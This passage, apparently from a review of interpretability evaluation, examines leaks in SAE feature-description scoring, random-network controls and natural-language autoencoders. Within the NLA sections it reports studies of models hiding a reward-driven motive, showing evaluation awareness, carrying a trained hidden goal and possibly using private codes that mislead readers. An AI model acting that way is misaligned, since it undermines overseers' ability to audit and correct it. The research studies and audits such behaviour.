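When a scorer does well on a fuzzing test, the description may have helped, or the scorer may have been able to answer from the test items alone. Even if the description helped, it may describe a pattern that was in the model before training. Checking for these two problems requires separate controls.

### Scoring well without reading the description

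Chen checked for leaks by writing explanation-free rules. These rules use only how a test item was put together, such as how many tokens are marked and where, and not the description or the text. The largest data set came from Neuronpedia, which had stored 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 SAE features of GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 active passages and five inactive ones.

The number of marks turned out to reveal the answer. In an active passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage. An inactive passage has no activations, so the software marks tokens at random. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens per active passage, rounded up. That average includes tokens below the 30% threshold, which get no mark in active passages. For example, if a typical active passage has activations of 10, 2 and 1, it gets one mark and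 an inactive passage gets three. Across the runs, active passages averaged 1.9 marks and inactive ones averaged 3.6.

Answering "yes" unless a passage had exactly n marks gave a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. For one feature, every active passage had one mark and every inactive passage had two, so counting marks gave the correct answer in all 25 cases.

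The rule had some help because Chen supplied n. Another version uses all the marks in a run, without labels, and answers "yes" for any passage with fewer marks than the maximum. It scored 0.905. Chen picked that version after looking at the data, but on 500 new features it still scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the models. On only 27 runs for Gemma 2 2B, it was not clearly better than the models. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen recreated them with a version of the site's software. That version also reproduced the stored order of the passages, which suggests the marks are right.

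Position is another leak. Neuronpedia cuts its 17-token passages around the token with the highest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91% of active passages. In a simulation test, a rule can therefore predict 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest. If a feature is active only on ninth tokens, the rule's correlation with the real activations is

r = √[(1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²)],

where π is the share of tokens that are ninth (1/17), and κ is the standard deviation of the ninth-token activations divided by their average. For 20 equally active passages and five inactive ones, κ is 0.5 and r is 0.89, whatever the feature responds to. Real features are also active on some other tokens, and the rule averaged 0.73 on them. Two models that read the descriptions of 49 such features scored only 0.48 and 0.39.

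The order of the passages in OpenAI's neuron data reveals which ones are most active, because the files list the top five first. Predicting activity throughout those five and none elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 never saw the order, so it could not have used it. Still, the result shows how high a correlation a scorer can get by knowing which passages are active, without knowing which words in them matter.

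Answers can also leak into a test from the explaining model's training data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that designs experiments on parts of a model and explains what each part does. Its explanations agreed fairly well with those human researchers had published for six tasks. But Claude had apparently memorised at least one of the published analyses and could infer others from superficial cues. A simpler system that designed no experiments did about as well.

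### Real and shuffled descriptions

Chen proposes that a score is evidence about a description only if

score with the real description > score of the best explanation-free rule ≥ score with a shuffled description.

This adds a baseline to the two in the definition of uplift. The stored fuzzing scores fail, since 0.838 is less than 0.969. But the leaks gave away the answers, so this failure doesn't show whether the scorers used the descriptions, and some may have used them well. Chen had to remove the leaks to find out.

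For fuzzing, Chen gave the inactive passages the same patterns of marks as the active ones. Rules based on the number or position of the marks then did no better than chance. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two models that produced the stored scores, had a balanced accuracy of 0.861 on the original items, and removing the leaks changed it by −0.001 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.003), so its score had not come from the marks. The other model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have relied partly on position, since it accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the central token had no mark. Neither model seems to have used the number of marks.

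For simulation, Chen cut new 64-token passages from web text, placing the active token at random. Each of 49 features had five active passages and five random ones. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of answers instead of writing text. These are the average correlations:

| | Real description | Shuffled description |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

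The best rule that always points to the same position scored 0.015. Jev therefore meets the criterion, and it did better with the real description for 46 of the 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B misses the second half of the criterion by 0.004, which could easily be chance, so the criterion needs a margin of error.

The shuffled control also rules out the possibility that a scorer ignored the description and guessed from the passage, for example by always picking unusual words. Such a scorer would get the same score with any description, and neither of these models did. The explanation-free rules cannot rule this out.

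To see what kind of knowledge earned the score, Chen splits the correlation in two:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

r_w is the correlation within passages and r_b is the correlation between passage averages. η² and η̂² are the shares of the variation in the real and predicted activations, respectively, that lie between passages. Of Jev's 0.331, about 0.285 came from within passages, so Jev was mostly picking out the right tokens rather than just recognising which passages were active.

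Some harder comparisons were closer. A predictor given the true average activation of every passage scored 0.166. Jev beat it on 34 of the 49 features, but the difference was no longer significant after Chen corrected for the number of tests.

A description can also fail the criterion and still be informative. On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, Jev scored 0.197 with the real descriptions and 0.017 with shuffled ones, so the real descriptions clearly helped. But 0.197 is below the 0.227 that comes from the order of the file.

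None of this shows that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on Neuronpedia's passages and on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Its scores were lower on the new passages, but a further experiment traced the drop to the length of the passages, not to the position leak. Chen also rechecked a published comparison of two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, in which the larger SAE led by 0.03 in fuzzing. Removing the mark leaks changed that lead by only 0.004. The evidence on rankings is still thin, because when Chen planted a position leak in half of a set of features, the test for distorted rankings missed it in all 200 trials.

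### How much depends on the settings

A score can be free of leaks and still change when someone repeats the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied one setting at a time for SAEs on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and measured how well each feature kept its score. Their measure is the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features),

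where "within" means the changes in one feature's score from one setting to another. An ICC near 1 means that features differ consistently, and they treat anything below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives Pythia first and Apertus second:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of active passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
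| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Paraphrasing a description barely changes its simulation and detection scores (bottom row), so these scores seem to depend on the description's meaning rather than its style. Paraphrasing does change fuzzing scores, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone.

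With a new random draw from the same texts, the ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. The average over all features doesn't show this instability because it stays fairly steady. Across four collections of texts, the average detection score for Pythia ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688.

The type of SAE affected scores less than these settings did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in scores and the type of SAE for under 7%. If a paper reports that one SAE is better after a single draw, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

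Chen's rankings were steadier than these, possibly because Chen used the same description of each feature on both sets of passages. van der Ben and colleagues also used only one scorer and at most 267 features per condition, and their design cannot detect a leak that is present under every setting. Paulo and Belrose avoid the explainer's influence by scoring features directly from their activations, but this rates the feature itself, so it can't show whether a particular description of it is good.

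### Descriptions of an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity, because they had deliberately left out the usual correction for running thousands of tests at once. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A transformer is the type of network behind most current language models. Before training, its weights are random numbers, so it cannot have learned anything about language.

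The experiments used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some kept their trained weights, and others were the versions saved before training. In the rest, random numbers with the same average and spread replaced either all the trained weights or all except the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that tokens become on entering the model. An SAE was trained on each model's activations, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features per SAE, and the descriptions were scored by fuzzing.

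For the largest model, the results for the trained and random networks overlapped. For the smallest, the random networks scored lower. In a further control, a trained model received fresh random numbers at every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word looked different. Scores then fell almost to chance. This is also some evidence that leaks in the test items did not produce the high scores, since such leaks would probably have raised scores in the control too.

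The control suggests an explanation. In a random network, "papers" still enters as the same list of numbers every time. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few patterns, x = Dz, where z says which patterns are present and the columns of D are the patterns themselves. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z,

which is a sum of the same few patterns in a new form, so an SAE can still find them. Real networks have other steps as well, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether random ones merely preserve this structure or add to it.

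The effect is like that of a codebook that assigns a random number to every word. Someone who studies the coded messages may notice that 4172 appears wherever the original text contains "papers". This pattern correctly predicts where 4172 will appear next, but it isn't evidence of learning, because the numbers were assigned at random. Similarly, one of the untrained networks had a feature that was active on "papers", and the explainer described it as the word "papers", often in contexts to do with written documents. That description helps predict when the feature is active, even though training did not produce the feature.

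Other descriptions of random networks contained a meaning that wasn't there. One feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described it as "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". The three passages share only a string of letters, but a reader could easily think the description refers to an abstract concept deep inside the model.

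In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE…*, several people replied that the result was valid but mostly revealed a weakness of the scoring, because features that respond to one token are the easiest to describe and random networks have plenty of them. In all nine examples that Heap and colleagues print from random networks, the passages that activate the feature most strongly share a single token. Commenters also pointed out that Anthropic had tried an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023 and could make little sense of the features that responded to more than one token. Another reply raised the less reassuring possibility that SAEs learn features of the text rather than of the model.

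Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score cannot show that SAEs find something extra in trained models, but they leave open whether SAEs do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes routinely comparing the trained network with many randomised ones, by running the same method on all of them and checking how often the randomised networks score as well.

### Random directions in a trained model

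Researchers can also leave the language model alone and randomise the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the features' directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a softer version, they let each decoder direction change but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

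The table shows their results for one common type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B. Rebuilding is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing is the accuracy of using a single feature to sort texts, for example by sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing others.

| | Rebuilding | Probing | Editing |
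|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by detection. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with a near-random decoder. They conclude that the usual tests can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

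This conclusion seems right about the tests, but the comparison is only weak evidence against SAEs. A limit of 0.8 leaves each direction a free component of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Activations in this model have 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A direction "near random" can therefore have a cosine of nearly 0.6 with almost any feature that training moves it towards.

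More importantly, a description of when a feature is active depends on the encoder, and the encoder was trained in both versions with a restricted decoder. The SAE with a random encoder is therefore the relevant comparison, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. That is still a lot of well-described features for untrained activation patterns, but far fewer than in the fully trained SAE. The inactive passages were also chosen at random, which makes them easy to reject, so a harder test might show a larger difference between the SAEs.

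Trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 rebuilding comparisons, 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, with only three training runs each. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs".

They found a more serious problem when they tested SAEs on invented data, where they knew the true features. They built each activation, a list of 100 numbers, from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth found 43%. If real models are similar, an explainer may accurately describe an SAE feature that the model itself doesn't use. The invented features switched on independently of each other,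 unlike those in real language, so the percentages may not apply to real models.

### Information about the text and about the model

The best evidence that generated descriptions carry information is Chen's test on clean passages, where the descriptions helped Jev predict the activations of 46 out of 49 features. The descriptions carry information about when a feature is active in text, but maybe not about anything GPT-2 learned, because a description of a token detector in a random network might pass the same test. Chen did not run the test on random networks, and Heap and colleagues did not use the clean passages.

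A description is better evidence of learning if it scores well and the feature does something that random networks rarely do. Heap and colleagues looked at how a feature's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both a high entropy and a high score. In random networks, entropy stayed low, and features with more varied tokens tended to have worse descriptions. The high-scoring features with varied tokens are therefore the ones whose descriptions are most likely to reflect something the model learned.

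Entropy misses features that respond to one word only in a certain context. A feature in the trained Pythia model was active on "Development", and in all three printed passages the word followed "Economic". Its entropy would be low even if it depended on both words. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) applies entropy to positions instead, with pᵢ as the token at position i's share of the influence on the feature. When a feature that depends on context is paired with one that responds to a particular token, this measure ranks the contextual feature higher in 73% to 84% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

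They used it to check SAE features that help to block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Most of the effective features responded mainly to position in the text, though it would be natural to describe such features as recognising harmful intent.

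## Descriptions written by natural-language autoencoders

The tests so far used descriptions of single neurons or features. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation and needs no collection of example passages. The method includes its own test, in which a second model reconstructs the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must contain information about the activation. The description could still be wrong about what the activation contains or does, and critics have focused on this since Anthropic published the method in May 2026.

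### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for three Claude models and several open ones. An NLA has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study (the target):

- The verbalizer turns an activation into text. Its prompt asks for a description and contains a placeholder token, and the activation goes in where the placeholder's own numbers would be. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets.
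- The reconstructor turns the snippets back into an activation. It sees neither the original activation nor the text that the target was reading.

Write h for the original activation, z for the description and AR(z) for the reconstructor's output. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between original and reconstruction,

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where E is the average over many activations and descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

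FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned h̄ would get an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would get 1. They scale every activation to a length of 1 beforehand, so the score ignores any information that the length carried.

Training begins with a warm start, because a verbalizer that has never been trained on activations in place of words writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and recorded the target's activation at the last token. They then had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features of each text that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the FVE was usually 0.3 to 0.4. The verbalizer learned its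 vocabulary from Claude's summaries, which were educated guesses about what a model might be computing, since Claude had no access to the activations.

After the warm start, the two parts train together without any summaries. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor converts each one back into numbers. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like those that led to small errors, while the reconstructor learns to convert the descriptions more accurately. This training raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

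A penalty keeps the text readable. If p(w) is the probability that the verbalizer now gives to w as the next token, and q(w) is the probability it gave after the warm start, the penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)].

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and it rises as the verbalizer drifts away from the style of Claude's summaries.

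### What a good reconstruction leaves open

The loss does not require a description to be true, or even to mean anything. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. More generally, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from the text. If a verbalizer swapped the words "rabbit" and "mouse" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions would get the animals wrong.

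Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their snippets and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order, but weaker evidence against one like the rabbit–mouse swap, which would survive translation into French.

A better check for such codes is to give the descriptions to a different reconstructor. When Denamganaï did this with the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, an outside reconstructor told true accounts from false ones as well as the verbalizer's own reconstructor did. For Gemma 3 12B, the verbalizer's own reconstructor did somewhat better. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small NLAs on artificial stories in which every fact was known, and private codes appeared in all five standard runs.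 The reconstruction depended on false wording that an independent reconstructor could make little use of. So codes can arise, but they are probably not the main fault of the NLAs now in use.

### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

A more common fault is confabulation, a fluent claim that is false or has no basis in the activation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example. In the text given to the target model, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly identified the topic as someone's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

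Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern with Claude Opus 4.6. Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most of the false claims were related to the subject. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They advise reading NLA output for themes and checking specific claims.

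The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, although deletion tests gave some reason to expect it to fall. Deleting a single true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so a verbalizer that dropped its false claims should have lost little reconstruction accuracy. The deletion results were also noisy from one text to the next, so reconstruction quality is a poor test of whether any single claim is true.

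Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, and the confabulation rate rose as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of claims. These figures may overstate the problem, because a true claim about what the model is computing could count as unsupported if nothing in the text confirms it. In the repeated runs, training raised the rate by at most about 11 percentage points, so most of the confabulation seems to come from the warm start.

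These descriptions are nonetheless informative. A language model given only a description from one of the released NLAs picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues also used a stricter version of the shuffled control, which substitutes the description of a near-identical text that has a different answer. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" use the same words, so a description that only mentions a loan would not help identify the lender. The advantage of the right description over the substitute grew early in training and stayed above its starting level.

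A description can be useful even when most of it is unsupported, because a wrong detail may still be partly right. "Kristopher Ellis" is the wrong name, but it correctly indicates that the text has reached a man's full name.

Dingeto tested how much the details of a description affect the score. He took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions by the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA and replaced them one at a time with false alternatives. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend on the gist. However, in a control, the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it misses specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would be 7% or 8%, which is still low.

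### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

An NLA also lets researchers experiment directly on the target, because the reconstructor can turn an edited description into numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit many times. This suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance.

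They tested this in three steps:

1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. The reconstructor turned the original and the edited description into activations. Subtracting the first from the second gave a direction Δ that stands for the edit.
3. They added this direction to the real activation at the line break, h → h + α‖h‖Δ/‖Δ‖, where α sets the strength, and let the model write on.

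With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and instead wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat".

This is a grade 2 test, because the researchers changed the state and a prediction about the result came true. It shows that the rabbit in the description corresponds to something the model uses. It is less clear whether that something is a plan to rhyme. Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the edit may have pushed the model towards words in the edited description instead of giving it a new plan.

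A second experiment deals with that objection. The system prompt offered Opus 4.6 a small reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and added the resulting direction at a single token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than it did with a random direction of the same kind. The word "penalty" does not make an odd number more likely by itself, so the edit must have acted on something earlier in the computation. However, the model's choice between odd and even depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to work through Anthropic's public service.

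### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld think people credit the reconstruction test with more than it can show. They imagine a description that links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model uses the state to break bad news gently. The apologetic words are enough to distinguish the state from other activations, while the remark about bad news is a claim about what the state does. If the reconstructor can already rebuild the activation from the apologetic words, deleting the remark won't lower the score. Replacing it with a false remark, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation. If they changed it very little, the false description would score about as well as the true one.

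They read the deletion experiment as support, because false claims close to the subject mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated false claims, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness rather than truth. All the claims in that experiment were about the input text, so it didn't test any statement about what a state does.

The steering experiments are the best reply to this, and Šekrst and Geld accept that the edits changed the model's behaviour. But they point out that the steering, not the reconstruction score, established this. They also read the reward experiment more modestly than Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who take it as evidence of what the model believed about the reward. A record of the instructions, or a simple tendency to favour even numbers, might respond to the same edit in the same way.

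This objection holds for the score, because a high FVE is not evidence that a claim about what a state does is true. It is weaker against a particular claim that has also passed a steering test. Researchers can use the reward description to predict the model's answers whichever reading is right. The difference matters when they want to know whether the model holds a belief, as safety researchers often do.

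Evaluation awareness is the most important example. A model that suspects a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement for general readers, reports that the descriptions showed signs of this suspicion 16% of the time on a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never voiced it, and under 1% of the time in ordinary conversations. The rate also rose and fell as expected when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state tracking artificial-sounding prompts, or the format of a benchmark, could behave the same way. The experiments show that some state distinguishes tests from real use, but not that this state is a belief about being tested.

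NLAs have a stronger record as a source of ideas that people then check by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers suspected faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched for such data and found it. The search could have found nothing, so it tested their suspicion whether or not the descriptions were literally true.

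The announcement also describes an auditing game, in which an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. The motive was to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which the model had learned about from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. Agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools, so the NLA helped, but most audits still failed.

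The game is weaker evidence that the descriptions reflect what is in an activation. The verbalizer began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained information from the fictional study, and the idea may have come from the verbalizer rather than the activation. That possibility matters when judging whether the text describes the activation, though not to an auditor who only wants to find the motive.

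Denamganaï tested the difference between identifying and describing directly. For about 95 conversations on each of two models, a language model wrote a short true account of the conversation, and then false rivals that altered one or two claims, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". A reader with the NLA's description had to rank the true account first. The measure is the gain,

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor),

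where the floor is the reader's score with shuffled evidence, and a perfect ranking scores 1. This resembles uplift, rescaled so that the best possible result is 100%.

Readers were good at matching descriptions to conversations, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen2.5-7B, but poor at telling the true account from close rivals. On the second task, a language model reading the descriptions gained 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. These accounts were claims about the text, which are the easiest kind to get right. In a further test, a hint in the prompt sometimes caused the model's answer. A linear probe (a simple formula) could detect this influence in the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

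### Information beyond the input text

Anyone who can record a model's activations can usually also read the text that produced them. A description that only restates the text therefore adds nothing, however accurate it is. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked two methods older than NLAs for this. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of an unmodified model. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. The test questions asked for facts connected with something in the text, such as the currency of a country. As a baseline, the same model got the text and the question, with no activation. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of question:

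| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, neither method did better than answering from the text, though LIT did on some kinds of question. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to recover the input text from the activations. Answering from the recovered text worked about as well as LIT on most of the tasks. A verbalizer could therefore have done well on these questions by recovering the text and then answering from its own knowledge.

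To find out whose knowledge a verbalizer uses, researchers trained a target model on invented people with invented countries, foods and games. Verbalizers without this training got none of the answers right. When the researchers instead trained only the verbalizer on these people, it gave the answers from its training between 12% and 50% of the time. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since there seem to have been no more than ten possible answers to each question. But a verbalizer that reported only what was in the target's activation would have had no basis for those answers.

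NLAs are trained much more on describing activations, and the evidence for them is better. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) chose three facts that a text can reveal without stating: a blogger's age group, a book's publication period, and the first language of someone writing in English. They removed texts that stated or directly implied the answer. Then they asked Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 wordings, giving it either the text or NLA descriptions of a few activations from the text. For almost every wording, it was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

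Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the text contained the information. The NLA gave Qwen3-8B information it could not work out when asked, which is valuable for studying what Qwen3-8B has picked up internally, but a stronger reader might learn nothing new from it. Some of the gain may also come from training the verbalizer to describe style, which it first learned from summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Giving Qwen3-8B similar training on the texts themselves would help settle this.

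Comparing two models that read the same text but have learned different things is a cleaner test. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used three copies of each of four open models. Each copy was trained to hint at one secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They applied each original model's NLA to its copies without retraining it. At tokens where the text was identical for all three copies and contained none of the words, the descriptions named the copy's own secret 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's secret at most 2.8% of the time.

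Restating the text cannot explain this result, because the same text led to three different answers. The verbalizer's own knowledge cannot explain it either, because the verbalizer was not trained on the secrets. In this case, the descriptions clearly carry information from the activation. But most descriptions did not mention the secret word, even though a word that shapes everything a model writes is probably easier to detect than most things an auditor would look for.

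Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, described activations that no text had produced. They made these by adding and subtracting the activations of single words, as in "king" − "man" + "woman". At the position of the word, the descriptions named the expected answer (here, "queen") 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. In cases where the description of the third word alone ("woman") never led to the answer, the descriptions of the combined activation still gave it 77% to 82% of the time. This is strong evidence that the descriptions closely follow the direction of the activation, but it doesn't show what the model does with that direction.

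### Attempts to make the claims checkable

To reduce confabulation, Bazzani and Mossing had a language model check each description against the text and added its verdict to the training reward. Doing this throughout training reduced false claims, apparently because the verbalizer learned to make less specific claims. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA trained for accuracy mentioned an event "involving Korean language or cultural participation" in a "likely university setting". This description is less likely to be wrong, but it would fit a great many notices, so it has the same weakness as "fires on important words".

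The researchers got better results when they trained normally for 500 rounds and then added the accuracy reward for only 50 more. Claims became substantially more accurate, while a language model's rating of the text's vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. However, the NLA got worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had injected into the target's activations.

Even with the ordinary reward, more training does not always improve the descriptions. All the scores that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for dating books and for revealing how the model had solved a mathematics problem. Performance stayed flat on a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little about how a model would have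 behaved otherwise, and they cite work in which NLAs did not help predict the effects of prompt edits.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction test itself. They noticed that a true and useful statement can earn no reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the description correctly says "horizontal". The average of left and right is zero, so the reconstructor can make no better single guess than before. Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation,

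x = ah + bε, with a² + b² = 1,

where ε is random noise, and it rewards a description for helping to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" now settles the matter. Compared with ordinary training, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B and from 81% to 73% for Apertus 8B. The descriptions remained about as useful as before. Even with this method, though, most of the claims had no support in the text.

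In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) abandoned open-ended description and trained a model to recover the original text from the activation. A separate model then answers questions from the recovered text alone. Anyone can compare the recovered text with the original to see which names and numbers are wrong. The method beat the best earlier one by up to 17 percentage points on questions about the gist and 9 on questions about details. But in more than a quarter of the best versions' outputs, repeated phrases made up at least half of the text. The method also recovers only the text, so it avoids claims about what the model is doing and offers no way to check them.

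Dingeto proposes training the target model both to predict text and to keep certain facts in a form that a linear probe can read from its activations. A probe independent of the verbalizer can then check what the verbalizer writes about those facts. In a small model, Pythia-160M, such a probe rated a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. Dingeto then edited descriptions to include false claims while still allowing the activations to be reconstructed well. The probe's figure stayed at 95% for the specially trained model but fell to 51%, about the same as guessing, for the ordinary one. The verbalizer stated the chosen facts correctly less than half the time, so the probe was the more reliable source. Developers have to choose the facts before training, so the method cannot check a claim about a motive nobody thought to include.

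## Whether descriptions predict the effects of changes

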